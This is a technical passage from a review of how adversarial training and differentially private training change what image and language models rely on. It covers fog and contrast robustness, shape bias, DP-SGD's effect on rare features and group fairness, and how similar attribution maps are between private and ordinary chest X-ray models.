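| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 59.6 | 76.2 |
| Average over all damage | 77.3 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 71.9 |

The loss on fog is more dependable than the loss on contrast. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on undamaged pictures, so losses on damaged pictures should be compared with that drop. In both studies, the network clearly lost more accuracy on fog than on undamaged pictures. On contrast, the network of Yin and colleagues lost 5 points, less than the 9 it lost on undamaged pictures, whereas the network of Chan and colleagues lost 34.

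### Why fine detail goes first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barring on a feather varies by 4 steps of brightness and the bird differs from the sky by 80. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8 steps per pixel can replace the barring with that of another species, but can only reduce the difference between bird and sky to 64. A network trained on such attacks learns to rely on the outline rather than the barring. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) gives a similar explanation, that attacks alter the middle and high frequencies and robust networks become less sensitive to those frequencies.

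Fog does more damage to an adversarially trained network because it disturbs the broad patterns that the network still uses. Yin and colleagues supported this by showing that removing fine detail is enough to produce the same trade-off. When they put a low-pass filter in front of a network with no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, but rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur.

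Chan and colleagues changed the frequencies more directly, by adding a training term that rewarded low frequencies in the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. This gradient shows where a small change would affect the loss most. They applied the term to a weak form of adversarial training that uses only one attack step. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 69.4% to 76.6%, while accuracy on fog fell from 63.0% to 56.6%. Reversing the term to favour high frequencies reversed both changes. Results varied considerably between runs, but the pattern fits the frequency explanation.

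This explanation has limits, because two kinds of damage with the same frequencies can have very different effects. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural pictures contain so much low-frequency information.

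A preference for low frequencies also doesn't account for most of the resistance to attack. When Chan and colleagues added their term to ordinary training, the network still scored 0% under a strong attack. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, reached a similar conclusion with networks trained to match human brain activity. These networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones and relied more on low frequencies. But when they pushed other networks towards low frequencies by scrambling the rest of the spectrum in some training pictures, robustness improved only modestly, even though the shift was much larger than in the brain-matched networks. The loss of fine detail looks more like a by-product of robustness than its main cause, at least in those networks.

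### What an average over corruptions hides

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the 15 kinds of damage and lowered it on seven. The average rose by almost four points, but this doesn't show that the network became more robust in general, because the average depends heavily on what the benchmark contains, and eight of the 15 kinds are noise or blur. Someone who runs a camera on a foggy coast would need an average that gives more weight to fog.

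Another common summary, mean corruption error, gives the opposite verdict. For each kind of damage, it divides the network's error by the ordinary network's error, and then averages the ratios:

mean corruption error = average over kinds of damage of (error of the network ÷ error of the ordinary network)

By this measure the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. Its error on fog was 27.4%, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary network, a ratio of 2.7. Its error on glass blur was 19.8%, compared with 43.2%, a ratio of 0.46. The ratios give most weight to the types of damage that the ordinary network handled well. Both summaries are calculated correctly, but neither shows that adversarial training increased the error on fog and reduced it on glass blur.

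Gains and losses on different kinds of altered pictures can nearly cancel out in the average. Chan and colleagues found that average accuracy changed by only 1.5 points, while accuracy fell by 30 points on fog and rose by 26 on Gaussian noise. Gavrikov and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3 averaged 53.0%, compared with 54.5% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was much lower on pictures with changed contrast (32.1%, compared with 83.6%) but more than ten points higher on several other sets.

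In the same study, accuracy on pictures with uniform noise fell from 38.0% to 26.1%. This fits the frequency explanation badly, because adversarial training should help with noise. The gains on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures may therefore not carry over to larger photographs.

Researchers still report averages. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, gives mean accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage at five severities. The same caution about averages applies to the ImageNet-C results in the research on backgrounds.

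### Shape against texture

Texture is mostly fine detail, so one might expect adversarially trained networks to classify more by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the usual test, which uses cue-conflict images. These combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. They are made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

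People have a shape bias of about 0.96. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, shape bias rose steadily with the perturbation budget, from 0.37 at 0.5/255 to 0.72 at 8/255. This appears to be a large move towards human vision.

However, the shape bias score depends a lot on how the images are made. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21% on the original images. Masking the texture outside the object's outline raised the same network's score to 66%, and shrinking the masked object to half size raised it to 88%.

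*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shape-bias ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, even if it is no better at recognising shape.

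One study used 6,000 cleaner images that show either a shape or a texture, and scored each network by how highly it ranked the right answer among all its classes. On the older images, 12 adversarially trained networks had a clearly higher shape preference than the ordinary baseline (p = 0.00005). The difference was not significant on the new images (p = 0.49), and adversarial training did not make the networks better at recognising either cue.

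This is a serious correction, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kim and colleagues assumed beforehand that adversarial training should not change shape preference, and counted finding no change as evidence that their test worked. Their images also show only one cue at a time, so the test measures whether a network can recognise each cue, not which one it follows when shape and texture conflict. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 recognised silhouettes better than the ordinary one (60.6% against 48.1%), but did slightly worse on sketches and barely better on outline drawings. Adversarial training probably does make networks follow shape over a competing texture more often, but the evidence that it makes them better at recognising shape is weak.

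Ordinary convolutional networks may not rely mainly on texture in the first place. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from pictures instead of using pictures in which these cues conflict. They found that the networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and contours. If that is right, adversarial training may weaken a network's use of the fine edges of a beak as well as the pattern of the plumage.

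### Clearer gradients and better transfer

Relying less on fine detail has benefits. An ordinary network's pixel gradients usually look like noise to a person, while those of an adversarially trained network tend to show recognisable parts of the object. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients have shifted towards low frequencies. Chan and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since their low-frequency term also made the gradients of a weakly adversarially trained network clearer. Clearer gradients help people see what a classifier responds to, but a network whose gradients look sensible can still make many mistakes.

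Adversarially trained networks can also be a better starting point for new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) adapted networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other classification tasks, and to detecting objects and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. A plausible explanation is that some of the fine patterns that help on ImageNet are specific to it, but the results don't establish this.

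Adversarial training with a small attack budget can also improve accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles. Gavrikov and Keuper found that training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 36.2% to 41.0%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by four points. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy on the renditions fell to 34.8%.

### How far the frequency explanation reaches

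Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by accuracy on unfiltered ones. This ratio was 0.63 for the ordinary network and between 0.73 and 0.78 for the ℓ∞-trained ones, which confirms the shift that Yin and colleagues described. But across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of robustness other than resistance to attack. On almost all other tests, networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to be more accurate. Shape bias was no better as a general predictor.

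Robustness to attack also weakens when the data change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it under 23 shifts in the data and six kinds of attack not used in training. Across 706 models, robustness on ordinary test data predicted robustness on shifted data almost linearly, although robustness on shifted data was much lower. A network that resists attacks better in clear weather will probably also resist them better in fog. Its accuracy on foggy images that have not been attacked is a separate matter.

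The current evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the early papers suggested. Adversarial training reduces reliance on fine detail, which can greatly lower accuracy when fog or low contrast obscures the broad patterns. The evidence does not show that the networks have acquired human-like vision or that a preference for low frequencies makes them robust in general. The loss of accuracy may also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues found that medical imaging models relied more on colour and remote-sensing models more on texture, so losing fine detail could matter more for satellite images of crops than for photographs of gulls.

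## Private training and the loss of weak and rare features

Private training limits what a model can learn from each example and adds noise. This mostly harms features that are weak or appear in few examples, whereas adversarial training reduces reliance on features that an attacker can easily alter. Theory explains the harm from private training fairly well for small networks. In experiments, private training often lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others, but the difference depends heavily on the batch size, the starting point and the measure of performance.

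### One update of DP-SGD

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the attack budget of adversarial training, and δ is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of records. If both were zero, adding or removing a record would not change the result. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, put typical values of ε between 1 and 10. They calculate that at ε = 8, an attacker trying to identify which of several equally likely people was in the training data can be more than 50% sure only if there are fewer than 18 candidates.

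DP-SGD achieves this by changing the usual update of the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × [ (1/B) × sum of clip(gᵢ) + noise ]

clip(g) = g ÷ max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, B is the batch size, η is the learning rate and C is the clipping threshold. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σₙ in every weight.

Private training first computes a separate gradient for each example. This gradient is usually small if the network already classifies the example correctly, and large if the example contains something the network has not learned. In the first layer, the gradient is the input multiplied by an error signal, so a faint feature moves the weights less than a strong one.

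Clipping then shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. In ordinary training, a few unusual examples can have a large effect because their gradients are large, and clipping removes much of that effect. Averaging divides the sum by the batch size, so a feature's contribution is proportional to the share of examples that contain it. For example, a batch of 256 Waterbirds pictures has on average only three water birds on land. Finally, the noise has the same size in every weight, regardless of how much the batch contributed to it.

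As an invented example, suppose nine in ten pictures contain a common feature that the network has mostly learned, with gradients of length 0.1, and one in ten contains a rare feature it has not learned, with gradients of length 5. In ordinary training, the common feature contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average gradient and the rare one contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so most of the update goes toward learning the rare feature. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 cuts the rare feature's contribution to 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that contribution is twice the noise, compared with ten times without clipping. If only one picture in a hundred contained the rare feature, its clipped contribution would be a fifth of the noise.

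Clipping has also changed the direction of the update, which originally favoured the rare feature by more than five to one and now weights the two features about equally. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier explanations of why private training harms some groups more. One was that small groups produce larger gradients and therefore lose more to clipping. Another study found that even a large group can lose more if its gradients are larger on average, and a later study attributed the harm more to the change in direction than to the loss of length.

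### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive what these steps do to common and rare features. In their model, each example consists of two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, either the class's common feature or its rare one, and the other contains only random noise. The network has one layer of trainable filters, followed by a second layer whose weights never change. Three quantities then determine how well the network learns a feature u:

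feature-to-noise ratio F = ‖u‖ / σₙ

clipping factor Λ = C / (‖u‖ + σₚ√d)

group share γ = the proportion of training examples that contain the feature

The strength of the feature is ‖u‖, σₚ is the standard deviation of the noise in the patches, and d is the number of values in a patch. For each group, Xu and Chen prove an upper bound on the test loss with three terms. One shrinks towards zero as training continues, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the cost of privacy, which is proportional to

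m / (Λ × γ × F)

where m is the number of filters for each class. Consider a common feature of strength 4 in 90% of the data and a rare one of strength 1 in the other 10%. The privacy noise is 0.5, and the patch noise adds 10 to the denominator of the clipping factor.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-to-noise ratio | 8 | 2 |
| Clipping factor | C/14 | C/11 |
| Group share | 0.9 | 0.1 |
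| 1 / (Λ × γ × F) | 1.94/C | 55/C |

The privacy term is about 28 times larger for the rare feature. The difference in share accounts for a factor of 9 and the difference in strength for a factor of 4, while clipping slightly reduces the ratio, multiplying it by 11/14. In the earlier example, clipping took more from the rare feature. The results differ because Λ depends on how large a gradient could become, and a stronger feature can produce a larger one. Λ does not account for the network continuing to make errors on rare examples, and so continuing to produce large gradients for them, after it has learned the common ones.

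The factor of 28 applies to an upper bound, so it does not mean the network will make 28 times as many errors on the rare group. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, in which the privacy term is proportional to 1/(γF²). With the same numbers, that term is 144 times larger for the rare feature. The constants in both bounds are unspecified, so neither ratio gives the size of the gap. In both bounds, however, the harm from privacy grows as a feature becomes fainter or rarer.

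For a fixed budget, the clipping threshold drops out of the upper bound. Berrada and colleagues give the approximation ε ≈ B√T/(σN) for T updates on N training examples, where σ is the noise in the summed gradients as a multiple of C. This makes the noise in each weight σₙ ≈ C√T/(εN), and the privacy term becomes proportional to

m√T / (ε × γN) × (1 + σₚ√d / ‖u‖)

γN is the number of training examples that contain the feature, so doubling it lowers the term as much as doubling the budget does. Changing the threshold C does not affect the term, because a higher threshold lets through more of each gradient but requires proportionally more noise. This fits the results of Berrada and colleagues, who got better accuracy by tuning the noise but not the threshold, and of Demelius and colleagues, who found that tuning only the threshold did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

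Xu and Chen's experiments agree with the theory but test it only weakly. On artificial data with four groups, more noise raised the test loss and widened the gaps between groups. But the groups with stronger features were mostly also the larger ones, so the effects of feature strength and group size are hard to separate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 3, cutting one digit's training images from 3,000 to 100 lowered accuracy on that digit from 97% to 71%. A network trained without privacy would also do worse with so few examples, and the experiment did not include one for comparison.

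The analysis also makes the strong assumptions that features do not overlap, that every example contains exactly one of them, and that every feature is much stronger than the privacy noise. The rare feature in the worked example barely meets the last condition. Xu and Chen also mention another 2026 analysis in which noise improves the performance of two-layer networks on data with very many dimensions.

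The theoretical model has no spurious features, because both the common and the rare features determine the class. The theorem therefore describes which core features a network fails to learn, not whether it relies on shortcuts instead. If a photo shows a faint bird on a large blue lake, one would expect a privately trained network to rely more on the lake to classify the bird, but nobody has derived that from this model.

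### Noise in the weights and adversarial attacks

Private training may also make a network easier to attack. Each update adds a little random noise to the weights, and after T updates the accumulated noise is proportional to √T. This noise is unrelated to the class, but it still affects the network's output, so an attacker can exploit it. It also tends to make the weights larger, whereas adversarial training of a linear model penalises large weights.

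Xu and Chen prove an upper bound on the loss under attack that adds the following to the ordinary bound:

attack budget × d^(1−1/p) × [ TC/m + σₙ√(Td)/m + σ₀√d ]

Here p identifies the norm that limits the attack, and σ₀ is the spread of the initial weights. The middle term comes from the privacy noise. The bound alone does not show that private networks are easier to attack than ordinary ones, because clipping also limits how fast the weights can grow (the TC/m term).

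The experiments leave the same question open. On the artificial data, the loss under attack rose with the noise, but only for some groups. Xu and Chen also made MNIST digits smaller by padding the images with background and shrinking them back to their original size. With the heaviest padding, a privately trained network's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% without an attack, and from 95% to 1% under attack. This suggests that weak features are especially easy to attack, but the experiment again had no ordinary network for comparison. A privately trained CIFAR-10 network scored 3% under attack, but ordinary networks often score close to zero too. Xu and Chen also cite earlier research in which privately fine-tuned networks could be robust under some settings.

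### When memorising helps

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, ask when a private network learns the signal in its training data and when it memorises the noise. Their network is similar, but each example contains the same signal, with its sign set by the class, next to a patch of noise that is unrelated to the class. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the length of that noise patch, so unlike the feature-to-noise ratio it does not involve the privacy noise. With n training examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the network learns the signal when

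SNR × nε ≥ 1 and SNR^q × n ≥ 1

and memorises the noise when

ε / SNR ≥ 1 and 1 / (SNR^q × n) ≥ 1

The exponent q, which is greater than 2, comes from the network's activation function. With q = 3 and 500 examples, a network trained at an SNR of 0.1 memorises the noise for any privacy budget of at least 0.1, so it can reach a low training loss and still do badly on new data. At an SNR of 0.2, it learns the signal for any budget of at least 0.01. In this example, strengthening the signal therefore helps much more than loosening the budget.

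Ding and colleagues conclude that private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training, but under their conditions this applies only when ε is below SNR^(q−1). That threshold is 0.04 in the second case and always below 1 if the signal is weaker than the noise. The unspecified constants could change these thresholds considerably, but the result is weak evidence of harm at privacy budgets between 1 and 10. Their analysis also leaves out clipping, so it can't capture the loss of large gradients from unusual examples, and it includes only one signal, so it has no rare groups.

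Memorising is useless in this model because the noise is unrelated to the class. Real data are often long-tailed, meaning that they contain many unusual examples, each of a rare kind, such as an oddly written 7. A network may be able to classify such an example only by remembering similar ones. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility by giving each class its own pattern of noise, so that a network can classify an example either by its signal or by its memorised pattern. The analysis includes both clipping and privacy noise. Its bound on the error grows faster with the privacy noise for long-tailed examples than for the data as a whole.

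In experiments at ε = 8, private networks did almost as well as ordinary ones on artificial data with strong signals, but much worse when the signals were weak, even when the noise patterns were distinctive. Zhang, Xie and colleagues then ranked test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones. This is better evidence than Xu and Chen's digit experiment because it compares private networks with ordinary ones, but it still shows only which images the networks got wrong, not which features they relied on.

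Ordinary networks also seem to memorise examples that break a spurious correlation. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025), Zhang, Pang and Mauw attacked a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds to find out which pictures it was trained on. At a false alarm rate of about 3%, the attack identified 31% of the training pictures in the most exposed minority group, but only 3% in a majority group, which is no better than guessing. The examples that most need privacy protection may therefore be the ones on which private training reduces accuracy the most.

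### Larger batches and pretrained networks

The early experiments that found large gaps between groups mostly used small batches. For a fixed number of passes through the data, quadrupling the batch size means a quarter as many updates. By the approximation above, each update needs only half as much noise for the same privacy budget. Pretraining on public data can also help, because the network already has useful features and needs fewer private updates.

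Zhang, Pang and Mauw trained private networks with batches of 1,024 and privacy budgets (ε) from 1 to 128. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was low at ε = 1 but improved with looser budgets, and they conclude that large batches can reduce the disparity between groups. On Waterbirds, they trained from scratch because ImageNet contains some of the same bird photographs, and pretraining on them would have undermined the privacy guarantee. Looser budgets did not bring the same improvement there, but the two experiments differed in both dataset and starting point. Waterbirds is also much smaller than CelebA, so the lack of improvement may have little to do with pretraining.

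Berrada and colleagues provide stronger evidence that private training need not widen the gaps between groups. They pretrained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays, using large batches and carefully chosen settings. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On one large X-ray dataset, the private network scored 89.24% at ε = 8, and the same network fine-tuned without privacy scored 89.97%. On another, the scores were 79.53% and 81.14%. On both datasets, the gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger for the private networks. Results for small groups varied more, but the average difference was close to zero.

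Demographic groups are not the same as groups with rare features. A collapsed lung presumably looks much the same in men and women, so a network could be equally accurate for both and still miss unusual forms of a disease. Equal accuracy also does not show that the network uses the same parts of the image, since private fine-tuning may distort pretrained features.

Pretraining also helps less when the new data need different features. Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Their theory allows pretraining to be worse than starting from scratch. X-rays differ from ordinary photographs by more than a rotation, but pretraining worked well for Berrada and colleagues, perhaps because their network was larger and had learned from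 far more images. How different the data look to a person is probably a poor guide to how useful the pretrained features will be.

### Bias in privately fine-tuned language models

In language, the rare feature may be an association that goes against a stereotype. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They then gave it prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "the man" or "the woman", and scored the toxicity of its completions. Before fine-tuning, completions about women were on average 0.018 more toxic than those about men. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.016, while private fine-tuning increased it to 0.052 at ε = 3 and 0.087 at ε = 20.

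The increase came from the completions about women, while those about men were roughly as toxic as before fine-tuning. The gap was larger with the looser budget, which is odd because a looser budget means less noise, and less noise should do less harm. Across all their measures, Srivastava and colleagues found that bias generally declined as the budget loosened, but with many exceptions.

In their results on race and religion, private fine-tuning reduced the model's bias less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it did not amplify it. The original model preferred the stereotypical version of a sentence to the anti-stereotypical one 60.2% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 57.3%, and private fine-tuning lowered it to between 58.2% and 60.1%.

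Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gender results to differences in how well the gradients converge. Texts with many female words had larger gradients than texts with many male words, and private training widened the difference. Clipping shrinks larger gradients more, so the model learns less from those texts. This fits the account of DP-SGD above, but the experiment did not vary clipping separately from noise. Another result fits less well. When they swapped the gendered words, texts with male words in originally female contexts had smaller gradients, but the model predicted them slightly worse.

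Adding a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped makes associations such as "she" with "doctor" as common as "he" with "doctor". In one comparison at ε = 50, this removed about half of the increase in toxicity bias under private training. That supports the idea that rarity is part of the cause, because the extra sentences changed how common the associations were without loosening the privacy budget.

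The training settings may explain some of the bias. All the models were trained with the same learning rate and a batch size of 16, which is very small for private training. The private models were also much worse at predicting text overall. Srivastava and colleagues point out that poor prediction can't be the whole explanation, since swapping the gendered words reduced bias without improving prediction.

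### How much tuning helps

In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argued that much of the disparity comes from poorly chosen hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Earlier researchers had usually tuned these settings for ordinary training and reused them for private training. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued that private training need not widen the gaps between groups if the settings are tuned for the private model.

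Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for each. For the table, they compared an ordinary model with two private ones, one that reused the ordinary model's settings and one whose settings they chose for overall accuracy.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Did private training widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
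| Adult (income) | Men and women | Yes | Yes, but not fully |
| LSAC (bar exam results) | Men and women | No | Yes |
| Compas (re-arrest) | Men and women | Yes | Yes, fully |
| ACSEmployment (employment) | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| CelebA (sex, from a photograph) | Faces with and without glasses | Yes | No |
| MNIST (digits) | The digit 2 and a much rarer 8 | Yes | No |

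Tuning improved overall accuracy on every dataset, but it removed the extra accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets where private training had caused it. Reusing settings from ordinary training was still worse, because it gave lower accuracy and less predictable gaps. Tuning can also reduce privacy, since the chosen settings can reveal something about the data.

So poor settings explain some of the disparity but not all of it. Tuning failed on both image datasets, where one group was rare or had part of the face covered. However, Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with batches of 256 or 512, so their results don't contradict those of Berrada and colleagues, who combined tuning with pretraining and much larger batches. Demelius and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve the direction of the update.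 It often helped and seldom did harm, but it didn't reliably reduce the gaps either.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. On the Adult data, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in AUC. On ACSEmployment, the reverse happened. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues measured AUC, whereas most earlier researchers measured accuracy, which may explain part of their disagreement.

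Private training can even narrow the gap in error rates between groups by making the model worse. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, privately fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, to detect toxic comments. Under the strictest privacy budget, the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 81% to 64% on one dataset and from 62% to 37% on another. Its error rates became more equal across groups defined by gender and race, mainly because it missed more toxic comments in most of them. Measures based on AUC showed bias increasing for most groups, as the model became less able to tell toxic comments about a group from harmless comments about other people.

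## Private chest X-ray models and their explanations

A private chest X-ray classifier can be about as accurate as an ordinary one and still base its answers on different parts of the scan. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, compared the explanations of private and ordinary models and found that they had little in common. But they did not compare two ordinary models with each other, and other research suggests that their explanations would differ a lot too.

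### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to the model's answer. Doctors usually see it as a heat map laid over the scan. Manna and Sett used five methods of making one, all based on gradients. The simplest, saliency, measures how fast the model's score for its chosen class, f, changes with each pixel xᵢ:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

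SmoothGrad averages such gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, changes it gradually into the real image x, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i between x′ and x

Grad-Shap is similar but uses several baselines. Grad-CAM takes the gradients at a late layer of the network, so its maps are much coarser, with only 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 regions.

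These maps are indirect evidence of feature reliance. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but reliance on a metal token depends on what happens when the token disappears. If a network is already certain of its answer, fading the token slightly may make no difference, so the saliency map could be dark there even if removing the token would reverse the answer. Different methods can also give different maps for the same model and scan. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or random training labels. For two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such a map may outline the ribs whether or not the network uses them. (Manna and Sett used neither method.)

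### The Privacy Invariance Score

Manna and Sett trained three kinds of ImageNet-pretrained network (ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-v2) to distinguish pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal scans, with 2,000 scans of each. They trained an ordinary version of each network and private versions with ε = 0.4, 0.7, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The ordinary versions were 95.5% to 96.6% accurate. The allowance for failure, δ, was 0.001, at least five times 1/n, where n is the number of training scans, so the privacy guarantee was weaker than it would appear from ε alone.

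The Privacy Invariance Score measures how similar the ordinary and private models' attribution maps are for a scan that both models put in the same class. Manna and Sett first counted the pixels with a positive attribution in one map and a negative one in the other, and discarded comparisons in which these made up more than 15%. They then took the positive pixels and calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings:

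score = (pairs of pixels in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A score of 1 means that the maps rank the pixels identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

Integrated Gradients and Grad-Shap failed the first step, with opposite signs on more than 45% of pixels, close to the 50% or so expected from random signs. Grad-CAM failed on 30–40% of scans, while saliency could not fail because it has no negative values. For the remaining methods and scans, the average score never exceeded 0.32 for any network, disease or privacy budget. At 0.32, only about two in three pairs of pixels are in the same order, compared with one in two for unrelated maps.

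Manna and Sett assumed that a private and an ordinary model with the same architecture should reason similarly when they give the same answer. The Waterbirds dataset casts doubt on this, because a network can classify a mallard on a lake correctly from either the bird or the water. The X-ray data may have had a similar problem. The tuberculosis scans came from a collection that supplied no scans of the other two classes, so a network could recognise tuberculosis from either the disease or some mark of the collection.

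The agreement figures for the models are also puzzling. The private models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all cases, except on normal scans under strict privacy budgets. If two models are each right on 93% of the scans in a class, they must give the same answer on at least 86% of them. Yet Manna and Sett report that agreement exceeded 50% in only about 70% of cases. Either some private models were much less accurate than this description suggests, or the agreement figure measures something else. The discrepancy matters because the score leaves out every scan on which the models disagree.

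### Differences inside the networks

To find out why the maps differed, Manna and Sett compared the networks layer by layer. They scored the similarity of the layers' activity from 0 to 1, correcting for similarities between the scans themselves. The early layers were very similar and the later ones less so. For EfficientNet at ε = 10, similarity fell from 0.94 in the first group of layers to 0.44 in the last. The shared ImageNet weights probably explain much of the early similarity.

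Manna and Sett also compared the two models' sensitivities, the gradients of the output with respect to each layer's activity. A statistical test found a relation between the models' activity in almost every layer, but no significant relation between their sensitivities in at least 93% of layers. Manna and Sett conclude that the sensitivities are independent and that this is why the maps differ. But the test may have missed a real relation, especially with at most 600 scans and thousands of values per layer.

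The differences did not consistently grow as the privacy budget became stricter, although they should have if privacy noise caused them. The last layers of EfficientNet had a similarity of 0.44 at both ε = 10 and ε = 0.4. When Manna and Sett repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-34 with the loosest budget seemed to differ most from the ordinary one. Its sensitivities had no significant relation to the ordinary model's in any layer, while at stricter budgets only the last two or three layers lacked one.

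Clipping could still be the cause, since DP-SGD clips gradients at every privacy budget. Differences unrelated to privacy could also be the cause. For example, the private X-ray networks trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for only 13 to 16. Training length is probably not the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 both kinds of network trained for 50 passes and the scores still stayed below about 0.3.

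### How much two ordinary models differ

Manna and Sett did not run the obvious control, which is to train a second ordinary network from a different random seed and compare its maps with the first one's. A score of 0.3 between an ordinary and a private network would be strong evidence that privacy had changed something if two ordinary networks scored 0.8, but no evidence if they also scored 0.3.

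The closest experiment is in *Agree to Disagree*, where Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) fine-tuned DenseNet-121 several times to detect oedema (excess fluid) on chest X-rays. They changed only the random seed or the order of the training scans, and accuracy stayed around 75%. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an attribution map which of two networks it came from, and defined

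consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. It was 0.33 for SHAP, a method related to Grad-Shap, and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, so the classifier was right about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. The maps differed in the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

This measure isn't directly comparable with the Privacy Invariance Score, because a small but consistent difference can identify a network even if most pixels rank similarly in both maps. Other researchers used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports values below 0.5 for SmoothGrad and above 0.5 for Grad-CAM when comparing two separately trained copies of one network. *Attention-based Saliency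 Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compares two training runs of a different kind of network and reports 0.12 for Grad-CAM and 0.71 for the most repeatable method.

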